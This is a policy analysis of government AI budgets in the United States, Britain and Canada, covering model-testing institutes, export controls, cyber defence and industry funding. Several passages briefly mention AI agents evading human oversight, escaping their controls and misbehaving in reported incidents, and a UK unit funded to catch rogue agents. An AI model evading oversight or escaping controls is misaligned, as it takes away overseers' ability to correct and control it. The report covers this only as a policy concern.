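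In its November draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposes $1.1 billion for NIST, more than the request but less than the House's $1.3 billion, which includes members' projects. Neither the committee's summary nor NIST's own comparison with the House bill gives a separate figure for CAISI, and the comparison shows the laboratory programmes as a single sum. For 2026, CAISI's amount appeared in the explanatory statement.

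Neither version had become law by mid-November 2026. Congress had failed to finish the 12 annual spending bills and needed a stopgap, Cowan (2026) reported on 1 September in *US House passes funding bill to avert government shutdown*. The Senate Appropriations Committee released the last five of its own 2027 bills only on 16 November. The stopgap funds the government through 11 December, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026). Under a stopgap, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate. The increase for CAISI was still only a request, and on 8 November the Associated Press still reported CAISI's budget as $10 million a year.

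A separate bill, proposed by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee backed it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation allows Congress to appropriate money later but provides none, and the gap between the two amounts can be wide. A 2022 law authorised $18.9 billion in 2027 for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, but the Senate committee's draft contains $8.8 billion.

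Obernolte thought his own bill's $20 million was "insufficient" for the centre's duties. He offered an amendment raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, for a similar reason. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure too but wanted to settle it later.

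Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, clearly wanted the centre to have more money, but he could not tell his colleagues how much testing each extra million would buy, so they had to decide without knowing. The $20 million in the bill is therefore less than he wanted, and it may reflect committee tactics more than fear of AI.

### A centre without a leader

In autumn 2026, the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017, also has a new title. A search of future budget documents for "artificial intelligence" may therefore miss some of the spending.

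According to the Associated Press report, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has served as acting director since then. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the administration could soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others argue that a centre closer to the president might gain influence and money. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more influence and money.

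A reader of the 2026 appropriation would not have learned any of this, because the budget line stayed at $10 million while the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing. Besides money, the centre lacks a permanent director, and without one it may struggle to hire 34 people even if Congress pays for them.

CAISSI's small budget does not prove that it is unimportant. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which led the writing of the AI Action Plan, had a budget of only $8.0 million in 2026. But writing policy costs little, while testing models takes computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, so a small budget limits a testing centre more than it limits a policy office. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

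### Export controls and the military

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, received $235 million for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee described the purpose as keeping sensitive technologies from foreign adversaries. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the administration asked for $215 million more for 2027, which would bring the total to $450 million. The new money would pay for special agents who pursue cases of theft of American technology, and for investigations into whether imports, including semiconductors, threaten national security.

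The Senate draft would provide $414.2 million, 76% more than in 2026. The president and the Senate committee agree on most of the increase, so it is firmer evidence than the proposed cuts that Congress usually rejects. BIS controls AI chips along with other goods that have military uses, so the full $450 million can't be counted as spending on AI.

Military AI is the largest gap in the American figures. Defence bills divide money by armed service and type of expense, such as pay, equipment and research, but seldom by technology. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft defence bill for 2027, for example, begins with $56.1 billion to pay the Army's active-duty soldiers. Spending on AI is scattered through other accounts, and the price of a drone may include its guidance software.

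The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for nuclear weapons, $115 million to speed up national security work with AI. That identifiable sum is a tiny part of what the military spends on AI, so any American total will understate competition and defence more than the other categories.

### Research and computing

The Genesis Mission is the administration's main programme for using AI in science. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge of connecting federal supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through a single AI platform. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In the July 2025 law, Congress had already given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI.

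*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) counted 297 projects by October. "Committed" doesn't necessarily mean that agencies have signed contracts or grants. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) used the word "pledges", so it is safer to read the total as an announcement.

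Some of the $5 billion may also be money that agencies already had. Fifteen agencies take part in the mission, and on the day of the announcement the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

The 2027 request also includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The administration wants to fund its AI plans in the department with money that Congress had approved for clean energy. Because officials named what they would give up, this is unusually good evidence that they put AI ahead of clean energy, but it doesn't show how they rank the risks of AI.

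General AI research has done less well. NSF asked for $655.2 million for AI in 2027, less than it planned to spend in 2025. The request would also cut the agency's total budget from $8.75 billion in 2026 to $3.96 billion. NSF expects it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%.

Congress seems unlikely to agree. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, reports $7.0 billion for NSF in the House bill in its *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), and the Senate draft keeps NSF's funding at about the 2026 level. COSSA also quotes the House committee's instruction that NSF favour research matching "vital national security priorities", including AI. The Senate committee likewise justifies AI research at NSF and NIST as a way to "enhance American competitiveness" in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations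 Bill, 2027*.

For 2026 Congress also provided $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics and students computing power and data that they could not afford. Obernolte, who also sponsored the bill to make the resource permanent, worries that without it only large companies will be able to do advanced research, and that they will do it behind closed doors. Some academics may use the resource to study how to make AI safe, and others will use it to build better weather models or chatbots.

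### Cyber defence

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect federal networks, power grids, hospitals and other essential services from attack. Its budget is among the most important for defending against AI-assisted hacking, and the administration wants to cut it.

The cut is $707 million in the White House budget office's summary of the 2027 request but about $360 million in the appendix to the same budget. MeriTalk found no explanation for the difference. Even the smaller cut is more than twenty times the increase the administration sought for CAISI.

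The White House attributed the cut to objections to CISA's work, so the cut does not necessarily mean that it cares little about cyberattacks. The budget office accused CISA of having been "more focused on censorship" than on protecting critical systems, a reference to the agency's earlier work against election misinformation. It also wanted to close offices that it thought duplicated state and federal programmes, and to return the agency to its core mission.

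A government might cut an agency's budget because it resents the agency or because it doesn't care about the threat the agency deals with. One way to tell is whether the agency's technical defences survived. CISA's election misinformation offices had closed the previous spring, and by the time of the request the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. If the administration objected only to those offices, it is hard to see why it needed to cut another $360 million, let alone $707 million, the following year.

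Congress has been less willing than the administration to cut. For 2026 the administration asked to cut CISA's budget by about $491 million, while members of both parties favoured a cut of $134 million. Congress then failed to pass a full-year appropriation for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, and the agency was still on temporary funding when the 2027 request came out. Its budget in that period depended more on a dispute over immigration enforcement than on anyone's view of the threat from hackers.

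### The American lines side by side

The table assigns each line to one of the seven categories. Most lines also pay for work unrelated to AI or for work on several risks.

| Budget line | Amount | Period | Stage | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10m | 2026 | Appropriation | Model testing |
| CAISI | $27m or $28m | 2027 | Request | Model testing |
| NIST's other AI work | About $45m | 2026 | Appropriation | Research on or with AI |
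| BIS, export controls | $235m | 2026 | Appropriation | Competition and defence |
| BIS, export controls | $450m | 2027 | Request | Competition and defence |
| BIS, export controls | $414.2m | 2027 | Senate draft | Competition and defence |
| AI for nuclear security | $115m | One-off, July 2025 | Appropriation | Competition and defence |
| Other military AI | No separate total | – | – | Competition and defence |
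| CISA | Cut of $360m or $707m | 2027 | Request | Protection against misuse |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5bn | Projects chosen by July 2026 | Announcement | Research on or with AI |
| Scientific data for AI | $150m | One-off, July 2025 | Appropriation | Research on or with AI |
| Energy Department AI supercomputers | $1.2bn | 2027 | Request | Building and adoption |
| NSF AI research | $655.2m | 2027 | Request | Research on or with AI |
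| NAIRR shared computing | $30m | 2026 | Appropriation | Building and adoption |

Adding up the rows would be misleading, because the Genesis total may include some of the money in other rows, and an announcement of $5 billion isn't comparable with an appropriation of $10 million. The 2027 request is the best place to compare lines, because one administration proposed all of them at the same time. For every extra dollar it requested for CAISI, the administration requested about $13 extra for export controls and $75 for new supercomputers, and proposed cutting at least $22 from CISA.

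In that request, the administration sought more money for CAISI to find out what AI models can do for hackers, and a much larger cut to CISA, which helps hospitals and power companies keep hackers out. Misuse therefore looks like a rising priority in CAISI's instructions but a falling one in CISA's total.

The ratio of 75 to one between supercomputers and testing is partly due to the price of the machines. The seven supercomputers would cost about $171 million each on average, more than six times CAISI's whole requested budget, and no testing office needs seven of them. Obernolte's proposal of $100 million a year is a better yardstick because he had the centre's duties specifically in mind. The administration requested just over a quarter of that amount, and in November 2026 the centre was still receiving a tenth of that amount.

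## What does the United Kingdom pay for?

A British government controls its budget more tightly than an American president does. The House of Commons votes on each department's money but almost always approves what ministers propose, so a sum the Treasury announces will probably reach the intended body. But the Treasury often doesn't say how many years a sum covers.

### From safety to security, and back to control

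In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The summit focused on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union named deliberate misuse as a source of serious harm, alongside "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misuse and misalignment were therefore both official concerns when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the same time. The institute built on a taskforce that the government had promised an initial £100 million that spring.

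In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI nevertheless kept researching loss of control, and later that year it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers.

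Ministers returned to the subject of control on 12 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would consider how the law on essential services should deal with "AI loss of control risk", which it described as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Officials were also working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The same day, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called for machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge".

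Burnham went further at the parliamentary committee hearing on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, a "dangerous tipping point" after which people might be unable to understand or control how AI improves itself. AISI's directors had briefed him on the growing risks a day earlier in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he asked the institute to publish.

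He also proposed four guardrails for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks; independent experts should check how developers manage them; and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good, which includes keeping it away from "bad actors". Misuse appears only in the last guardrail, although it ranks far ahead of control in the British budget.

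### What the 2025 Spending Review provided

At the June 2025 Spending Review, the government gave its AI plan £2 billion for the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030, Highways Magazine reported. That averages £500 million a year. AISI's £240 million is 12% of the total, and the Sovereign AI Unit's "up to £500 million" is at most 25%. Much of the rest would go towards building and adoption. Civil Service World lists a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the public computing power available to researchers, and Highways Magazine adds new university courses, fellowships, scholarships and a fund to help public services adopt AI.

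In October 2025 the science department published plans to give AISI £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of 9% in cash terms (DSIT, 2025). If prices rose by 2% a year, AISI's budget in 2029–30 would buy about 16% less than in 2025–26.

AISI's line is the smallest of the nine in the plan, and one of only two that are lower in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The other is the contribution to EU research programmes, and DSIT attributes that fall to the end of a temporary guarantee and an automatic correction to Britain's payments. The remaining seven lines rise. The National Measurement System, Britain's counterpart to NIST's standards work, goes from £130 million to £145 million. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research and has a programme called Safeguarded AI, goes from £184 million to £400 million.

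DSIT says only that AISI's figure reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". It doesn't explain why the same operations should cost £6 million less, though the 2025–26 figure may have included one-off costs. This looks like the incremental budgeting that Wildavsky described, so the lower figure is weak evidence that ministers had become less afraid of advanced AI. It does suggest that, as late as October 2025, nobody with power over the budget thought the danger was growing fast enough to need a bigger institute.

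These are plans, and DSIT warns that actual spending may differ. The department has given itself more freedom to move research money between years and to take it from programmes that underspend.

The government planned to spend far more on general AI research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most public research money, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, its biggest investment area. That averages £400 million a year, nearly seven times AISI's planned budget. Some of it may help to keep AI under control, since the strengths UKRI wants to build on include explainable AI and systems that keep a human in the loop. But UKRI describes the general aim as turning research into products, better healthcare and better public services, so most of the money belongs under research or adoption. The £2 billion for the AI plan may include some of the £1.6 billion, so the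 two shouldn't be added together.

The Sovereign AI Unit has spent its money more slowly than the headline figure of £500 million suggests. Its fund launched in April 2026, according to Ingham (2026) in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. By June, the then chancellor, Reeves, had reported three equity investments and support for six companies. AISI's £60 million a year is likely to be spent on schedule because it mostly keeps existing staff and laboratories running, whereas an investment fund first has to find companies worth backing.

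### Larger promises for industry in 2026

Before the October Budget, ministers had announced several larger sums for industry. In March, Reeves promised £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technologies, with the aim that Britain would adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, according to O'Donnell (2026), in *Rachel Reeves announces £2.5billion investment in AI to boost UK economy*. O'Donnell doesn't divide the sum between the two technologies, and some of it may repeat earlier promises.

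In June, Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, announced a strategy for "sovereign" computing power alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry (Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026)). A contest for AI start-ups with ideas for improving public services followed in August (HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026)).

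All of this money is for building and adopting AI, except whatever share of the March package goes to quantum research. These commitments matter for interpreting the October package, because a government that had just promised £1.1 billion for chips had less reason to include chips in its next announcement.

### The October 2026 package, line by line

John Healey, the chancellor and a former defence secretary, presented his first Budget on 28 October 2026. Two of its AI items were not in the Treasury's announcement of 24 October.

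| Budget line | Amount | Period reported | Announced | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | None | 24 October, repeated in Budget | Protection against misuse |
| AISI, additional money | £120m | None | 24 October, repeated in Budget | Model testing (mixed line) |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | None | 24 October, repeated in Budget | Protection against misuse |
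| National Cyber Shield | £60m | None | 24 October, repeated in Budget | Protection against misuse |
| Sovereign AI Fund, additional money | £60m | None | 24 October, repeated in Budget | Building and adoption |
| Sovereign AI research procurement scheme | £60m | None | 24 October | Building and adoption |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | None | 24 October | Building and adoption |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Three years | 24 October | Research on or with AI |
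| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | None | 24 October | Building and adoption |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15m | None | 24 October | Building and adoption |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | None | Budget day | Misalignment research (closest fit) |
| Cyber security of public services | £24m | None | Budget day | Protection against misuse |

**Biosecurity** is the largest budget line, at £165 million. HM Treasury assigns £100 million to a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million to wider surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. Ingham reports that the laboratory will be an independent non-profit. Once ministers have signed over its funding, the money should be harder to take back than a department's internal budget.

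According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), the companies' contribution consists of £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI and up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support from Anthropic, none of which is included in the table.

The Treasury wants the extra £120 million for AISI to keep Britain "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks" through testing, research and technical standards. That description covers every kind of risk, without mentioning hackers or loss of control.

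**Cyber defence.** The NERV Centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks, and £25 million of its £60 million is a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. The Treasury did not say when the tools would be in use or how far they would act without human oversight (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The same Budget that would fund these agents also set up a unit to catch agents that escape their controls. The £24 million added on Budget day is for hospitals, schools and local authorities.

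Koopman links the £40 million unit on rogue AI agents to the growing use of agents by businesses and public services. No other spending item in the package mentions the risk of agents escaping their controls.

**Industry and skills.** The Sovereign AI Fund gets an extra £60 million to invest in robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing, and another £60 million goes to its procurement scheme. Smaller amounts pay for a chip design academy, partnerships with regional mayors and a prize that will first reward work on health.

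**Jobs.** The first plan listed in the Treasury's announcement is £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. The AI Economics Institute's £23 million over three years, about £7.7 million a year, is for closely related work. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) notes that the government did not explain how the two sums relate. Healey said he shared working people's concerns, and job losses are probably the AI risk most voters think about. Yet this funding is very small compared with the rest, partly because employing economists costs little. Protecting people who lose their jobs would cost far more and would come from the welfare budget, where nobody would label it AI spending.

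### How much of the package is for security?

The Treasury did not publish a total. The ten lines announced on 24 October add up to £621 million, the same figure EconoTimes reached. The three lines for protection against misuse come to £295 million, or 48% of the total. AISI's mixed line makes up 19%, and the £206 million for industry, skills and economic research makes up 33%.

The two Budget-day lines bring the total to £685 million. Misuse protection gets 47% of this, AISI 18%, the unit for rogue agents 6%, and the rest 30% (shares are rounded). Koopman reports "more than £700m". The £10 million a year for research on jobs might explain the difference if the government counted it separately from the AI Economics Institute and included at least two years of it.

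A month later, the Prime Minister's Office cited "another £500 million", which is hard to match with these budget lines. Model testing, cyber defence and public services total £274 million, or £314 million with the unit for rogue agents. Adding biosecurity gives £479 million, which rounds to £500 million. If officials reached the figure this way, about a third of the money Burnham cited in a statement on human control was for biosecurity, which his description left out.

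The same statement mentions £200 million "at the last Spending Review", also without a breakdown. The closest published figure is AISI's £240 million, but officials would more naturally have called that "over £200 million", so they may have meant something else.

The 48% depends on some debatable choices. Under different ones, protection against misuse takes somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the £621 million October package. The share falls to 43% if the Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund is counted under building and adoption, since it subsidises British companies. It falls to 33%, the same as the share for industry and skills, if the £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures is also left out, since a country would want these against natural epidemics. If AISI instead spent all its new money on risks from hackers and weapons, the share would be 67%.

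Under any reasonable reclassification, control ranks ahead of misuse only if AISI spends nearly all its new money on control and most of the biosecurity money counts as ordinary public health.

### Did Britain put security first?

Taken alone, the October package suggests that ministers ranked security above industry. The security lines, including AISI and the two Budget-day additions, make up 70% of the £685 million. AISI's share of the AI plan funded at the 2025 Spending Review was 12%. Since new money reflects recent decisions better than old budgets do, this suggests that security had risen in the government's priorities.

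The percentages are weaker evidence of the government's priorities than they appear. The Treasury chose what to put in the package, and its ministers had already promised money for industry in March, June and August. The chip announcement alone was more than twice the total of the October security lines. The 12% also excludes the government's 2025 spending on cyber defence and biosecurity outside the AI plan, so the shift since then was smaller than it looks.

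EconoTimes notes that the government's announcement of 24 October identified no savings to pay for the plan. In *Budget 2026 speech*, Healey (2026) said he had used part of the margin his predecessor left against the rule that taxes must cover day-to-day spending, and had rejected both broad tax rises and deep cuts to services. The whole AI package, at £685 million, is also small for a Budget. Official forecasters expected Britain to pay £14 billion more in debt interest that year, about twenty times as much. A chancellor can find £685 million without deciding that AI matters more than some other danger, so the package is weak evidence of how the government ranks AI risks against, say, floods or Russian submarines. It is better evidence of how ministers ranked the AI spending lines against one another, because they chose them all together.

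The Treasury justified the security budget lines by arguing that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats". It said the money would give investors confidence and help drive adoption. A minister could accept this argument while seeing security mainly as a condition for growth. The promise to protect the country from "hostile threats" fits misuse much better than misalignment, since there is no hostile actor behind an AI system that fails or drifts from its purpose.

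### What AISI's increase shows

If the government has become more worried about losing control of AI, the clearest sign is probably AISI's extra £120 million. The money raises the institute's £240 million settlement by half, whereas a year earlier ministers had planned to cut its cash budget.

How much this raises AISI's yearly budget depends on how many years the new money covers, which is not given. Assuming the original £60 million a year continues, AISI would have £100 million a year if the new money covers the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, or £84 million a year if it covers five years. Either would more than reverse the planned cut, which an extra £6 million a year would have cancelled.

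A budget of £100 million a year would also widen the gap with the United States. At the exchange rate in EconoTimes' report, it would be about thirteen times the American centre's 2026 budget, compared with eight times for the planned £60 million. If Congress granted the full 2027 request for the American centre, the ratio would fall to about five to one.

Such sudden growth, after a year when officials planned only to maintain operations, shows that someone senior reconsidered the institute. Several changes could explain this. Models had become more capable, and testing them had probably become more expensive. Britain also had a new prime minister and a new chancellor, so the growth may reflect the change of leadership as much as a new fear among people already in office. AI agents had misbehaved in widely reported incidents over the summer, though there were also many reasons to worry about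 hackers at the time.

AISI tests models both for their usefulness to criminals and for their tendency to escape control, and the Treasury's wording could describe a budget for either. The 2025 renaming suggested a focus on misuse, while ministers' speeches in autumn 2026 suggested a focus on control. The increase is good evidence that the government became more concerned about advanced AI, but much weaker evidence of which risks it had in mind.

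Healey put the £40 million for rogue agents into a separate body with a narrow purpose, rather than giving it to AISI or cyber defence, which already had funding lines in the same Budget. Two weeks earlier, the Cabinet Office had said that it was preparing for incidents involving AI agents. The new unit will detect and respond to agents that have already escaped their controls, but the October package has no separate funding line for preventing such escapes by building systems that keep to their makers' aims.

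### Whether money followed the control statement

Burnham's statement came 33 days after the Budget and contained no new money. He pointed back to the £500 million that Healey had already announced. The £40 million for rogue agents also came before the statement, but his warning in November suggested much greater concern than the spending in October had.

The prime minister did give AISI more work. It will publish details of new international standards for discussion within the G20, offer its expertise to other governments and support companies with independent evaluations of their models. The Treasury had listed technical standards among the purposes of the £120 million, so that money may already cover some of this work. The rest will compete for funding with the institute's other testing.

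Other parts of the government's response cost it little and would barely appear in any budget. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he had earlier given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. Ministers are considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could require operators of essential services to guard against AI systems that evade oversight, and the Cabinet Office wants near misses reported as well as accidents. If these rules become law, much of the cost will fall on hospitals, utilities and technology companies and, as with the EPA's asbestos bans, will not show up in public spending.

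Narayan defended this mixture of law and expertise with an example from 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He called that a modest start, insufficient for the problem, but thought the principle mattered more than the number. AISI, with more than a hundred technical experts, is well staffed by comparison. Unlike the inspectorate, though, it is a research organisation, and companies' cooperation with its tests has been largely voluntary.

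Even in the statement on human control, the measures for Britain itself were mostly about cyberattacks. Burnham ordered an investigation into an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had apparently made possible, and a review of every department's defences. The government also promised a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. His proposals on control were mainly requests to other countries and AI companies, which cost a government very little to make.

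Larger sums could next come in the Spending Review that Healey has scheduled for 2027. He will then have to decide whether to give the unit for rogue agents a permanent budget, and whether to include AISI's £120 million in the baseline for its later budgets or treat it as a one-off. By then the spending may be harder to track, because AISI's budget could move to a different set of accounts. Narayan's October speech carried the name of a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which suggests that ministers have reorganised the departments responsible for science.

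## What do Canada and the European Union pay for?

Canada and the European Union both promise far more public money for computing power than for finding out whether AI is safe. Canada pays for safety testing through a small public institute, while the EU legally requires companies to test their own models and employs a modest staff to check the results.

### Canada's priorities

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the current Canadian strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets three aims: trust, opportunity and sovereignty. Its most ambitious target is to raise the share of Canadian businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

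In its strategy, the government treats safety as a means to that target. "Trust makes adoption possible," it writes, and it sees low trust and low AI literacy as the main obstacles to wider use. Its evidence of low trust includes a finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The government uses that figure to explain why businesses are slow to buy AI, rather than to ask whether those people are right.

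The section on protecting Canadians covers deepfakes, disinformation, biased decisions about jobs and loans, and the abuse of personal data, which are misuse and accidents in this report's terms. It does not list loss of control, although it mentions agents and the "cyber and national security threats" from advanced systems. The security chapter of the November 2026 budget, the Government of Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), likewise opens with cyberattacks, disinformation and financial crime.

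The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing note for ministers, cites the Bletchley Declaration's warnings about both misuse and alignment as reasons for setting up the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, the same initials as the American centre). The institute's budget is therefore a mixed line that covers both risks.

### The 2024 package

In April 2024, then Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a C$2.4 billion package from the coming budget, which he presented as a way to "secure Canada's AI advantage". The law firm Goodmans summarizes the main amounts in *Canada Looking to Maintain “Competitive Edge” in AI with $2.4 Billion Commitment*, and Librarianship.ca reproduces the budget's wording on safety and enforcement.

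| Budget line | Amount | Share of package | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and companies | C$2bn | 83.2% | Building and adoption |
| AI start-ups and adoption in critical sectors | C$200m | 8.3% | Building and adoption |
| AI help for small and medium-sized businesses | C$100m | 4.2% | Building and adoption |
| Workers whom AI may displace | C$50m | 2.1% | Building and adoption (closest fit) |
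| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | 2.1% | Model testing (mixed line) |
| AI and Data Commissioner | C$5.1m | 0.2% | Regulation and enforcement |

The safety institute's share is low, at 2.1%, partly because the total includes C$2 billion for computing power. Without that money, the institute's share would be 12%. The institute's funding covers five years from 2024–25, an average of C$10 million a year, while the commissioner's covers only 2025–26.

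The commissioner's C$5.1 million was meant for the first enforcement of the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died in January 2025 when Trudeau suspended the parliamentary session, so there was no act to enforce when the fiscal year began. Treating the announcement as evidence that the government feared AI accidents would therefore mean counting money for a law that was never passed.

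### What Canada enacted and spent

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the budget implementation act, Bill C-69, secured the institute's C$50 million when it received royal assent on 20 June 2024. But Canadian departments get most of their money through annual votes, so a five-year figure is partly a plan. The institute opened in November 2024, more than seven months into its first fiscal year. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes its funding as an initial budget, which is a commitment rather than actual spending.

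The government has been slow to spend the computing money. It did not invite applications to build the public AI supercomputer until April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). When a senator asked how much of the 2024 money had been used, Pierre Moreau, who speaks for the government in the Senate, said he would answer to the best of his knowledge, and began with a research tax credit and the latest budget's C$925 million.

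The 2024 and 2025 budgets together promised about C$2.13 billion for computing, less than the C$3 billion suggested by the senator's description of C$2 billion from the 2024 budget "followed by another $1 billion" from the next one. Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025), a reposted newspaper report, explains that C$800 million of the C$925.6 million in the November 2025 budget came from funds the government had already set aside, so only C$125.6 million was new.

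The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, calculated that almost 90% of the direct AI funding in that budget was not new. The budget also redirected C$25 million of Statistics Canada's existing money to the agency's programme for measuring AI use. Together with the C$800 million, that makes C$825 million of old money in a total of C$950.6 million, or 87%, which fits the institute's estimate. Ministers were consulting on a new strategy at the time, so the budget is weak evidence of what they feared in late 2025 and mostly reflects that they had not yet decided.

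### Canada's money in 2026

Canada's spring economic update of April 2026 described six pillars of its coming AI strategy but proposed no funding (Global News, 2026). The amounts came in June, and *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) lists the largest, including C$700 million more for the Compute Access Fund, which helps companies pay for computing power. The safety institute gets another C$50 million.

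| Budget line | Amount | Period reported | Stage | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI infrastructure (C$800m of it from earlier funds) | C$925.6m | Five years | Budget, November 2025 | Building and adoption |
| Compute Access Fund, additional money | C$700m | None | Strategy, June 2026 | Building and adoption |
| Regional AI initiative, additional money | C$500m | None | Strategy, June 2026 | Building and adoption |
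| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | C$500m | None | Strategy, June 2026 | Building and adoption |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, additional money | C$50m | None | Strategy, June 2026 | Model testing (mixed line) |
| Government Transformation Fund | C$1bn | None | Budget, November 2026 | Building and adoption |
| Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | C$176.3m | Five years | Budget, November 2026 | Regulation and enforcement |
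| 500 megawatts of computing for Canadian companies | No amount | None | Budget, November 2026 | Building and adoption |

The institute's C$50 million is 2.2% of the strategy's C$2.3 billion. New Space Economy's longer list of the strategy's items adds up to about C$2.7 billion, probably because it includes C$500 million of financing from a state-owned bank. The institute's share of that total is 1.9%. Both shares are close to the roughly 2% it received in 2024.

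Wildavsky's incrementalism would predict a constant share, but the institute's promised total has doubled, a larger increase than the 50% Britain added to AISI's settlement. Under the strategy, the money is for tracking emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models", so, as with AISI, the increase doesn't show which risk ministers had in mind. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) puts total funding for the safety institute and Canada's three national AI research institutes at over C$200 million, which would leave the research institutes with at least C$150 million.

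The November 2026 budget put much more into adoption. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend C$1 billion to bring AI into its departments while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029. The money may not all be spent. The Logic, a business news site, reports that in February 2024 the government gutted an earlier scheme to buy from start-ups because departments had consistently failed to meet their spending obligations.

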